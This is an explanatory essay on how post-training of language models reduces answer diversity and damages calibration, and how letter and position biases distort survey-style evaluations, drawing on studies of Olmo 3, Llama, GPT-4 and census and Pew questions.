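Annotators seem to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025), known as typicality bias, that annotators tend to favour replies to which base models assign a higher probability, even when the replies are equally correct. Even a reward model that captured annotators' preferences perfectly would reproduce this bias, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't remove it.

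The formula shows what the bias would do on its own. Suppose the reward for an answer is α × log *p*₀(a), where α measures the strength of the annotators' taste for typical text. Substituting this into the optimum gives

*p*(a) ∝ *p*₀(a)^(1 + αβ).

This is the starting model's own distribution at a temperature of 1/(1 + αβ). The invented base model from the first section has probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. If α is 0.1 and β is 20, the temperature is 1/3 and the probabilities become 0.01, 0.64, 0.27 and 0.08. If α is 0.5 and β is still 20, the second answer's probability rises to 0.96. This can happen even if no annotator has an opinion on driverless vehicles.

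Typicality bias is therefore the purest version of the mode-collapse reading, because it strengthens whichever answer already led and never changes the order of the answers. A preference for a particular stance can reverse the order, as it did for the model that started at 20 per cent. Typicality bias would also explain why 7, already the most common answer of Llama-3.1's base models, became so dominant. Its weakness is that annotators' taste for familiar prose would have to carry over to single numbers and the letters of survey options, which annotators rarely compare.

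West and Potts found related evidence in poetry. They asked the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full for four-line poems, and paid people to compare the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. On all four topics, the base model wrote the poem judged most original, but it wrote the preferred poem on only one. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The experiment was small, with five poems per model on each topic, and pleasantness isn't the same as typicality. Still, training on these judgements would do little to reward originality.

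### What supervised fine-tuning contributes

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow answers without any reward. Each training example pairs a prompt with one written reply, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that reply. The loss reaches zero only when the model gives the reply a probability of 1. If a dataset contains one request for a random number, and the reply is 7, nothing in the data shows that 4 would have been just as good.

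In principle, other training examples can restore the spread of answers. If many similar prompts have different replies, a model that can't tell the prompts apart does best by matching the frequencies of those replies, much as a base model does with internet text. The narrowness then depends on the replies in the dataset, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuned models can be more varied than their targets.

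Many datasets have fewer independent authors than their size suggests, because a few other models wrote the replies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This habit is not a value, but the model learned it from the content of that data, as it might have learned a stance.

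### Where variety disappears in Olmo 3

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports a study by Liu that attributed the loss to preference optimisation. In that study, supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, all the sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Other studies have attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning or the reward stage.

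Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data explained some of the disagreement. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of post-training. Three lineages start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model:

- Think models reason at length before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
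- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions.

The researchers drew 16 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from summarising news to writing stories. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. Their main measure converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the distance between replies to the same prompt. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage. The researchers used the prompts in the PRISM rows to test whether models impose a single perspective on contested topics.

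| Lineage and task | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Think, PRISM | 25% | 22% | 22% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Instruct, PRISM | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | – | – | 93% |
| RL-Zero, PRISM (mean of six models) | – | – | 95% |

The Think models lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages changed little. The Instruct models had also lost more of the base model's diversity by the end of supervised fine-tuning than DPO then removed, although the paper describes them as collapsing at DPO. Instruct fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and it raised average diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level. DPO then removed most of that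 gain. On PRISM, the task closest to opinion questions, the Instruct models had lost 65 per cent of the base model's diversity before DPO, which removed only another 11 percentage points.

The comparison supports the idea that narrow fine-tuning data narrows the replies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two lineages also differ in their starting weights and in whether they reason before answering. Karouzos and colleagues tested the second difference by making the Think models skip their reasoning. Diversity on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, against 0.408 for the base model, so the reasoning itself wasn't keeping the answers similar. The lineages lost their diversity at different stages but finished at about the same level.

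The RL-Zero models are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always collapses a model's distribution. They kept nearly all of their diversity on contested topics, even though they were trained with no penalty for leaving the starting point (an unlimited β in the formula). This is probably because their rewards concerned checkable tasks, so no stance on a contested topic was rewarded more than another. Rewards did narrow replies on tasks closer to the rewarded ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, the final reinforcement learning stage reduced the Instruct model's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. RL-Zero models are also much weaker assistants than the others, and some of their diversity may remain only because training changed them less.

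These results favour mode collapse more than value shift. Fine-tuning reduced the Think models' average diversity in stories and summaries as well as in replies about contested topics, and a model with low diversity on one task tended to have low diversity on the rest. However, the Think models' losses were steepest on PRISM and TruthfulQA, at 78 and 79 per cent, which would be unexpected if the narrowing were completely independent of content.

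The main measure also gives little information about stances, because two replies can count as close in meaning if they discuss the same considerations in the same order, even if they reach opposite conclusions. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used a second measure of how far replies imply or contradict one another. A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM it was 1.09 for the base model, 1.04 for the final Think model and 0.95 for the final Instruct model, a far smaller change than the drop of nearly 80 per cent on the main measure. The researchers could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected a real range of views or just incoherence.

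### Whether the lost variety was worth having

A base model's replies vary partly because many of them are bad. Given a question, it may answer, ask another question or produce computer code. An assistant that stops giving the bad replies becomes less varied, but that loss is harmless. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that removing bad replies explains much of the lost diversity, and that longer answers explain much of the rest.

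They mainly compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat, drawing five replies to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between replies rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, which is the usual loss of diversity. But the average reply length also rose, from 37 words to 412, and the average helpfulness score from GPT-4 rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

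Lake and colleagues looked for information that appeared in the base model's replies but not in the chat model's reply. On the forum questions, base replies with a lot of new information tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat model had covered. One long reply from the chat model could contain useful points that were scattered over several replies from the base model.

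Stances changed in a similar way. GPT-4 sorted the replies to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while the chat model answered "both" much more often and more consistently across samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different replies express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single reply presents a range of reasonable views. The chat model's stances were narrower by an entropy measure, but someone who read only one reply would see more sides of the argument than in a reply from the base model.

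The study also suggests that some narrowing can happen without further training. When the researchers put a few examples of good assistant replies in the base model's prompt, vocabulary overlap on the controversial questions rose from 0.17 to 0.23, about a third of the way to the chat model's level. On the forum questions it rose from 0.11 to 0.24, more than halfway to the chat model's 0.34. The weights did not change, so the prompt must have narrowed the distribution by making clear what kind of text should follow. This fits the view that a base model's spread comes partly from uncertainty about who is writing.

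Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality-control explanation on six tasks where they could check the answers. They measured how much of the lost diversity remained among only the correct outputs. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent remained, so nearly all of the loss came from removing errors. The figure was 38 per cent on another programming test, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and 83 per cent on a test of following detailed instructions. Quality control therefore explains some of the loss, but how much depends heavily on the task.

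No such calculation is possible for a survey question, because none of the answers is an error. Researchers keep only the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them, which leaves no gibberish for post-training to remove. A model that would explain both sides in a longer reply can't do so here, because it has to put its probability on single letters. It may settle on a middle option, if there is one, and appear to hold a moderate view firmly. Lake and colleagues therefore give a good reason not to regret much of the variety lost in free text, but their explanation doesn't account for text-davinci-003 putting 0.99 probability on a single option, or for Llama-Instruct favoring 7 over ten other equally correct integers.

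## The view that the model has lost calibration

Post-training may also have made the model overconfident. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. On this view, a base model's probabilities are similarly well calibrated, but post-training pushes them too close to 0 and 1, and narrow answers to opinion questions are another example of this error. The evidence for overconfidence is strong, but most of it comes from questions with right answers.

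### Ten questions

Suppose a base model answers ten factual multiple-choice questions. On five of them, it gives its leading answer a probability of 0.8 and gets four right. On the other five, it gives its leading answer a probability of 0.4 and gets two right. The probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated on this small set. After post-training, it picks the same ten answers but gives each a probability of 0.97. It still gets six right, so its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.37.

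Expected calibration error (ECE) turns such gaps into a score. Researchers sort answers into bins by probability, usually ten bins, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average probability|.

The base model in the example has an ECE of 0, and the post-trained model has an ECE of 0.37.

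Some studies compute the ECE from only the leading answer to each question, and others from every option. Suppose the post-trained model gives each of its 30 rejected options a probability of 0.01. Four of them, or 13 per cent, are correct. Counting all 40 options halves the same model's ECE to 0.185. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that guesses at random among four options, with a probability of 0.25 on each, has an ECE of zero.

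### From one temperature to further training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question, as long as the prompt showed the lettered options. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports a quick experiment on models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. In the ten-question example, the same temperature would lower the confidence from 0.97 to about 0.68 and the ECE from 0.37 to about 0.08.

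A single temperature can work this well if training has sharpened every distribution by roughly the same factor, as typicality bias would, but it can't restore distinctions that training has erased. In the example, the adjusted model still gives 0.68 to both the five answers that were mostly right and the five that were mostly wrong. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature could not fix.

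The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained model. OpenAI counted all four answer options, so the gap for the leading answers alone was probably larger.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models and their post-trained versions on MMLU, running each post-trained model with and without its chat format. The table shows the post-trained models' accuracy with the chat format.

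| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained without chat format | ECE, post-trained with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
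| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every post-trained model was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. The average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 without the chat format and to 0.22 with it, so most of the increase came from the new weights. The paper gives these increases as 13.1% and 15.8%, but they are absolute differences of 0.131 and 0.158. It describes its measure as covering all four options, but the figures look as if they cover only the leading answers. A nearly certain model with an accuracy of 58 per cent would have an ECE of about 0.42 on its leading answers and only 0.21 across all options. The results are therefore hard to compare with GPT-4's.

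Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the probability they assigned to "true" was 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who gave it, so evidence for the answer can't explain the extra confidence.

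Xiao and colleagues tried to repair calibration with a little more training. Their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains a post-trained model on factual questions and their correct answers. One version also penalises calibration error directly. They trained the models on 3,000 questions and tested them on 2,000 others from the same sources. The table shows the ECE for leading answers.

| Model | After preference training | With a fitted temperature | After calibration-aware fine-tuning |
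|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

The extra training beat a fitted temperature on all four models here, but the temperature did better on all four on a measure that covers every option. On questions from a different source, the extra training did clearly better for Olmo and Mistral, while the temperature did slightly better for the other two. Xiao and colleagues chose these models partly because they were badly calibrated, and noted that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) continues the comparison, using both methods as baselines for a newer one on the same four models. Calibration-aware fine-tuning has a more basic limitation for opinion questions, because it needs correct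 answers to train on.

### Why training on rewards damages calibration

Base models are calibrated partly because of how developers train them. Suppose that, among questions that look alike to a model, a certain answer is right 60 per cent of the time. If the model gives it a probability of *p*, the average training loss is

L(*p*) = −0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*).

The derivative of the loss, −0.6/*p* + 0.4/(1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 0.6. The loss there is 0.67, compared with 0.70 at *p* = 0.7 and 1.42 at *p* = 0.97. A miscalibrated model could therefore reduce its loss just by adjusting its confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an easy improvement is unlikely to remain after base training.

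As the previous section explained, rewards without a penalty favour putting all the probability on the best answer. Suppose one of two answers has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. A model that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.60 on average, while a calibrated model that gives it 60 per cent of the time earns only 0.52. Many benchmarks create a similar incentive, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

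Nakkiran and colleagues tested this account in more than 650 experiments, with models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They drew 50 replies to each question and grouped the ones that gave the same answer in different words. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on correctness when they answered without reasoning first. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. In one lineage built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that was also trained with DPO.

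*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can damage calibration too, although it uses the same kind of loss as base training. The two results are compatible, because the argument from the loss applies only to questions like those in the training data. A model can match the frequencies in a set of instructions and still be overconfident on an exam in another language. Training towards slightly less than full certainty reduced the calibration error, with little loss of accuracy.

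Reward models can add to the problem by favouring a confident tone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2024), who found that the reward models used in PPO often score confident replies higher, whether or not they are correct. By the formula in the previous section, even a modest difference in reward between "definitely" and "probably" can make the confident wording dominate. This explains overconfidence in what a model writes better than overconfidence in the probabilities it assigns to answer letters, because a letter has no tone. Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence in the letters to preference optimisation's tendency to exaggerate annotators' preferences. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions and makes the model concentrate probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

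### Three meanings of an answer's probability

To call a probability miscalibrated, we need to know which frequency it should match. On a factual question, researchers usually compare it with how often the answer is correct. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the shape of the Earth to show that there are other options. It supposes, based on a 2022 survey of American adults, that about 80 per cent of people say the Earth is round, 10 per cent say it is flat and 10 per cent are unsure. A model's probability for "round" could then mean any of three things.

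| Meaning of the probability | What it should match | Shape of the Earth | Enthusiasm for driverless vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the answer is true | How often such answers are correct | Nearly 1 | No correct answer |
| Forecast of how many people choose it | Its share in a named population | About 0.8 | Its share in a survey |
| The model's own tendency to give it | Nothing outside the model | How often the model replies "round" | How often the model picks that option |

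A model's confidence can't be checked against the truth on a contested question. If moral questions have right answers, as some philosophers hold, a model could be too confident that the death penalty is wrong. But nobody can calculate its expected calibration error (ECE) without an answer key that both sides accept. A question about the respondent's own enthusiasm doesn't have even a disputed answer key.

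The model's own tendency, by contrast, always matches the relevant frequency. If a model puts 0.97 on B and a researcher samples 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, about 970 will be B. If a base model puts 0.40 on B, about 400 will be. The probability describes only what the model will do, so post-training can change it but can't make it a worse forecast.

Wagner and Abend go further and call much of the reported overconfidence a "category error". If someone must predict one toss of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the best prediction is always heads, and a model trained to give its best answer should do the same. This explains well why narrowing can be rational, but it is less convincing as a defence of post-trained models on factual questions. GPT-4's letter probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Whatever the new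 probabilities were meant to represent, they were a less reliable guide to when to trust the model.

### Calibration to people

A model's forecast of how many people choose each answer can be checked against the actual split. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual score, expected calibration error (ECE), fails for such forecasts when the most common human answer is treated as correct. The paper used a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An imaginary model that reproduced the people's split on every item had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task. The imaginary model's leading answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100 per cent, but its average confidence was only about 75 per cent.

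By this standard, a model that gave a probability of 0.99 to the majority's answer every time would be almost perfectly calibrated. Text-davinci-003 would score better because of the same narrowing that made it a poor match for real groups.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's distribution with people's on each item. One of their measures is how much probability would have to move to make the two identical. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced this distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. A method that works well for calibrating a model to correctness can therefore do little to make it match human disagreement.

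Wagner and Abend object that Baan and colleagues confuse the share of people who choose an answer with the probability that it is correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) illustrates the difference with a crowd that splits 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent over four options. Those shares are calibrated probabilities of correctness only if the leading option is right on 60 per cent of the questions that produce this split, but it could be right on all of them. The objection matters less for surveys, where researchers want to predict the split itself.

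Base models probably lacked this kind of calibration too. They are trained to match how often each answer follows a question in the training text, and the people who write about driverless vehicles online are not a random sample of adults. In Santurkar and colleagues' study, the base model davinci matched people's answers better than the post-trained text-davinci-003 did, but still not well. If these models were forecasting people's answers at all, post-training seems to have made a mediocre forecast worse.

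### What would support this reading for opinions

A fair test would have to ask the model to predict a person's answer. The prompt could state that Pew interviewed a randomly chosen American adult in a particular year, give the question and options, and end where that person's answer should appear. The probabilities the model gives to the option letters could then be compared with Pew's results. If the base model gave a probability of 0.40 to answers that 40 per cent of people chose, and the post-trained model gave the same answers 0.97, post-training would have damaged calibration to that population.

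Researchers should compare a model's probabilities with people's answers question by question, because averaging within bins can hide errors. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on two questions, and 90 per cent of people say yes to one and 10 per cent to the other. The average share of people saying yes in that bin is 50 per cent, so the binned error is zero, although the model is wrong by 40 percentage points on each question.

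A post-trained model may still be able to write down the right percentages. If it can, it has kept the information but doesn't express it in its letter probabilities, which would count against a loss of calibration. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests that models can do this, at least for the distributions it tested. But written percentages also need checking. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to write their confidence in each option on MMLU, Qwen3 30B's ECE was 0.40 for the base model and 0.68 for the post-trained one in its chat format.

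Rewording questions is another way to test for lost calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2 Chat's answers depended more on how a question was phrased than the Llama 2 base model's did. If an assistant gave one opinion a probability of 0.97, then gave a different opinion 0.97 after a rewording that kept the question's meaning, neither probability would predict its answers across wordings well. That would suggest overconfidence more than a settled value, though mode collapse could also produce it.

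If a general loss of calibration explains the narrowing, the models that are most overconfident about facts should also narrow most on questions with no correct answer. An early comparison doesn't fit this prediction. In the MMLU results, the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B had a lower ECE than the 8B version (0.11 against 0.17). Yet when West and Potts asked for random integers one at a time, the larger Llama-Instruct model's answers were further from uniform than the smaller one's. Two models are too few to settle the question, especially as the larger one's higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence. But the comparison suggests that a model can be better calibrated on facts and still have a more collapsed distribution on other tasks.

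## Whether the spread of answers reflects opinions or answer-letter habits

The three readings treat the base model's spread of answers as a mixture of many writers' views, as variety that training later removed, or as a forecast that training later made worse. But a base model might spread its probability over A, B, C and D because the content of the options hardly affects its answer. The spread would then not describe anybody's opinions and would be a poor standard for judging the assistant.

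### Forty-three models and a census form

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner tested this in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They asked 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. These included base models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama 3, and post-trained models such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they took each model's answer distribution from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

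The questions ask for facts about a person, such as sex, health insurance and income. A model has no such facts to report, but the answers of about 3.2 million people show how much the spread should vary from question to question. Their answers on sex split almost evenly, while most say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model that reflected the population behind its training text should therefore give a much narrower distribution for the question about birth.

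The entropy of each base model's answers was similar from question to question, regardless of the census responses. Entropy differed far more between models. It rose with model size, and the larger models' answers were often close to uniform. Since a model's size has no bearing on what the census measures, such as how many Americans have health insurance, the researchers suspected a habit unrelated to the questions' content.

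They measured one such habit, A-bias, by presenting the options in every possible order and averaging the probability of the letter A. With *k* options, a model that responds only to content would average 1/*k*, so

A-bias = average P("A") − 1/*k*.

Every model had a substantial bias toward choosing the answer labeled "A". The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in post-trained models as in base models.

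### Letter, position and content

In that test, A always came first, so a preference for the letter looked the same as a preference for the first position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters and positions separately for five model families, so that a list could begin with "B. Male" and continue with "A. Female". Both habits were statistically significant on most questions. The letter habit was more common, and it persisted in larger models, weakening less than the position habit did.

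The researchers guessed that models choose A more often because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced B with I, an even more common first word, small models favoured I. Using labels that are about equally frequent, such as R, S and N, made the letter habit somewhat less common but strengthened the position habit, so better labels don't solve the problem.

Averaging over option orders removes the advantage of any letter or position, but it can also mislead. Suppose a question has two options, "favour" and "oppose", and a model's letter habit multiplies the odds of whichever option is labelled A. The table shows the probability of "favour" for four invented models.

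| Model | "Favour" is A | "Favour" is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A by 9 to 1, ignores content | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No letter habit, evenly split on content | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prefers A by 9 to 1, leans 3 to 1 towards "favour" | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Prefers A by 99 to 1, leans 3 to 1 towards "favour" | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The first model's answers look strongly supportive with the options in one order and strongly opposed in the other. Averaging the two orders makes them look evenly split, like the second model's. We can tell the models apart by calculating entropy before averaging as well as after. The second model has 1 bit in each order and 1 bit after averaging. The first has 0.47 bits in each order and 1 bit after averaging, so 0.53 bits of its apparent spread come from the order of the options.

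The last two rows show a drawback of the correction. Without a letter habit, a 3-to-1 lean would give "favour" a probability of 0.75, but averaging reduces this to 0.61 or 0.51. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover 0.75 in both cases, if letter and content combine in this simple way.

### What the correction left

After averaging over answer orders, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the entropy of the base models' answers was close to the maximum on every question, regardless of model size. For the small models, a strong letter habit could have hidden a preference for certain answers, as in the last row of the table. This explanation is weaker for the large models, many of which already gave near-uniform answers in the original order. The results were similar when the open-weight models were prompted in eight other ways, including one that asked them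 to answer as if they lived in a US household.

This counts against treating a base model's letter probabilities as a mixture of writers' answers, because such a mixture should put most of the probability on "no" for the question about giving birth. The test covers only bare multiple-choice questions, so the text a base model writes may still reflect such a mixture. Kadavath and colleagues also found that large base models are well calibrated on lettered factual questions, which shows that some of them can connect letters to content when the question has a right answer.

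The entropy of post-trained models' answers varied much more between questions, so question content had more influence on their answers. Yet their corrected distributions were usually wider than the census distributions, and mostly no closer to them. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

The wide corrected distributions are consistent with the narrowing in earlier sections. A model that puts 0.99 on the letter A in every order of the options has a very narrow distribution each time, but a uniform distribution over the answers after averaging. The corrected entropy therefore doesn't measure how narrow the model's answers were in any one order.

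### Why the most divided groups seem best represented

A model with near-uniform answers will seem to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. If *C* is a group's answer distribution over *k* options and *U* is the uniform one, the KL divergence between them is

KL(*C*‖*U*) = log *k* − H(*C*).

The only thing about the group that matters here is its entropy. On a yes/no question, a group that splits 55 to 45 is 0.01 bits from uniform, and one that splits 90 to 10 is 0.53 bits away. The first group looks much better represented, whichever answer it prefers. (The study measured the divergence in the other direction, which ranks groups the same way on a single two-option question.)

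Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models with the populations of US states, and again when they used opinion questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. It explains several of Santurkar and colleagues' results. The base models in that study were closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whose answers are also the most evenly spread. The models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and these groups' answers are among the least evenly spread.

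The researchers suggest that text-davinci-003's shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups might also be an artefact of how it responds to answer order and labels. The evidence for this is weaker. They left OpenAI's models out of the opinion surveys because of the cost, so they did not retest text-davinci-003. Santurkar and colleagues also found the political shift when they shuffled the answer options. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the base models' apparent closeness to particular groups than on text-davinci-003's political shift.

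### The same fault in a chat model

Letter habits can also make a post-trained model look worse than it is. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested how well models predict the answers of 22 American groups, defined by traits such as religion, income and party. Each prompt named the group, and they measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's letter probabilities and that group's answers. They then fine-tuned models on 3,229 other Pew questions to reproduce each group's full distribution of answers. In the table, lower figures mean the model's predictions are closer to people's answers.

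| Source of answers | Pew questions | General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning | 0.109 | 0.148 |

Before fine-tuning, the chat model's answers were much further from people's than the base model's were. But the base model barely beat a uniform distribution, and naming a group in the prompt did not steer it. People with similar levels of education give similar answers, but the base model's answers did not follow this pattern when the prompt named a level of education. A larger base model, Llama-3-70B, did better than uniform, at 0.138 and 0.160, but worse than uniform when the prompt was worded differently.

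Suh and colleagues attribute the chat model's high scores to the high probability it puts on one token, such as A. On an ordered scale, A is usually an extreme answer, which increases the model's average distance from people's answers. If people split 10, 40, 30 and 20 per cent over four options, a model that always chooses A is 1.6 steps from them on average, while one that always chooses B is 0.8 steps away. The scores alone can't show whether the model favoured the letter A or the strong opinion often listed beside it, but reordering the options would.

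Fine-tuning removed most of the difference between the two models. Their final scores differed by only 0.003 on the Pew questions and by 0.027 on the General Social Survey questions. Post-training had therefore not made the chat model unable to give a spread of answers. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The recovery doesn't show that the chat model had retained information about public opinion that its letter habit masked, because fine-tuning supplied tens of thousands of real answer distributions and greatly improved the base model too. It also doesn't rule out that the chat model had values of its own, since training a model to predict what Republicans or atheists will say would override an adopted opinion as well as a preference for A. A more telling experiment would be to fine-tune the model on factual questions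 with the right answers spread evenly over the letters. If its match to public opinion then recovered, the letter habit would be the likely cause.

### Wording, order and typing errors

People answering surveys tend to agree with leading questions, to favour options near the top of a written list, and to answer differently when a question asks about forbidding something instead of allowing it. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models for five such patterns. They made 2,578 pairs of original and altered Pew questions, and drew 50 answers to each version at a temperature of 1. Some alterations were only spelling errors, which don't significantly change people's answers.

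No model followed the human pattern on all five. The results for option order are the most relevant here. The table shows the size of the average percentage-point change in how often Llama 2 chose an option at one end of the list when the researchers reversed the order.

| Model size | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 24.9 | 9.8 |
| 13 billion parameters | 45.8 | 9.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | 5.1 | 0.5 |

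The base models depended more on order at every size. However, changes in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so a chat model could choose the first option on some questions and the last on others, whatever their content, and still score close to zero. The result may therefore be compatible with Suh and colleagues' finding that the 7-billion-parameter chat model heavily favored A. The prompts also differed, since Tjuatja and colleagues, unlike Suh and colleagues, did not ask the models to answer for a particular group.

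Post-training made the models' answers less sensitive to leading questions and to the change from "allow" to "forbid", as we would expect if the answers reflected settled views. But it made them more sensitive to misspelt words, which shouldn't affect a settled view. Where misspellings significantly changed the answers of both the base and chat model in a pair, the effect was 81 per cent larger on average in the chat model.

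People who are confident of their opinions are harder to sway by rewording a question. Tjuatja and colleagues found no such link between narrow answers and stability in seven of their nine models. Llama 2 70B Chat was an exception in their full results, where its narrower answers changed less under all five kinds of alteration.

### Newer models

There appears to be no direct rerun of the census study on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest is Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, which covers 41 base and post-trained models but uses 12 benchmarks with right answers. The researchers rotated the options so that each one appeared once beside every letter. They then split the usual measure of letter bias into two factors:

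unevenness of letters chosen = flip rate × positional skew.

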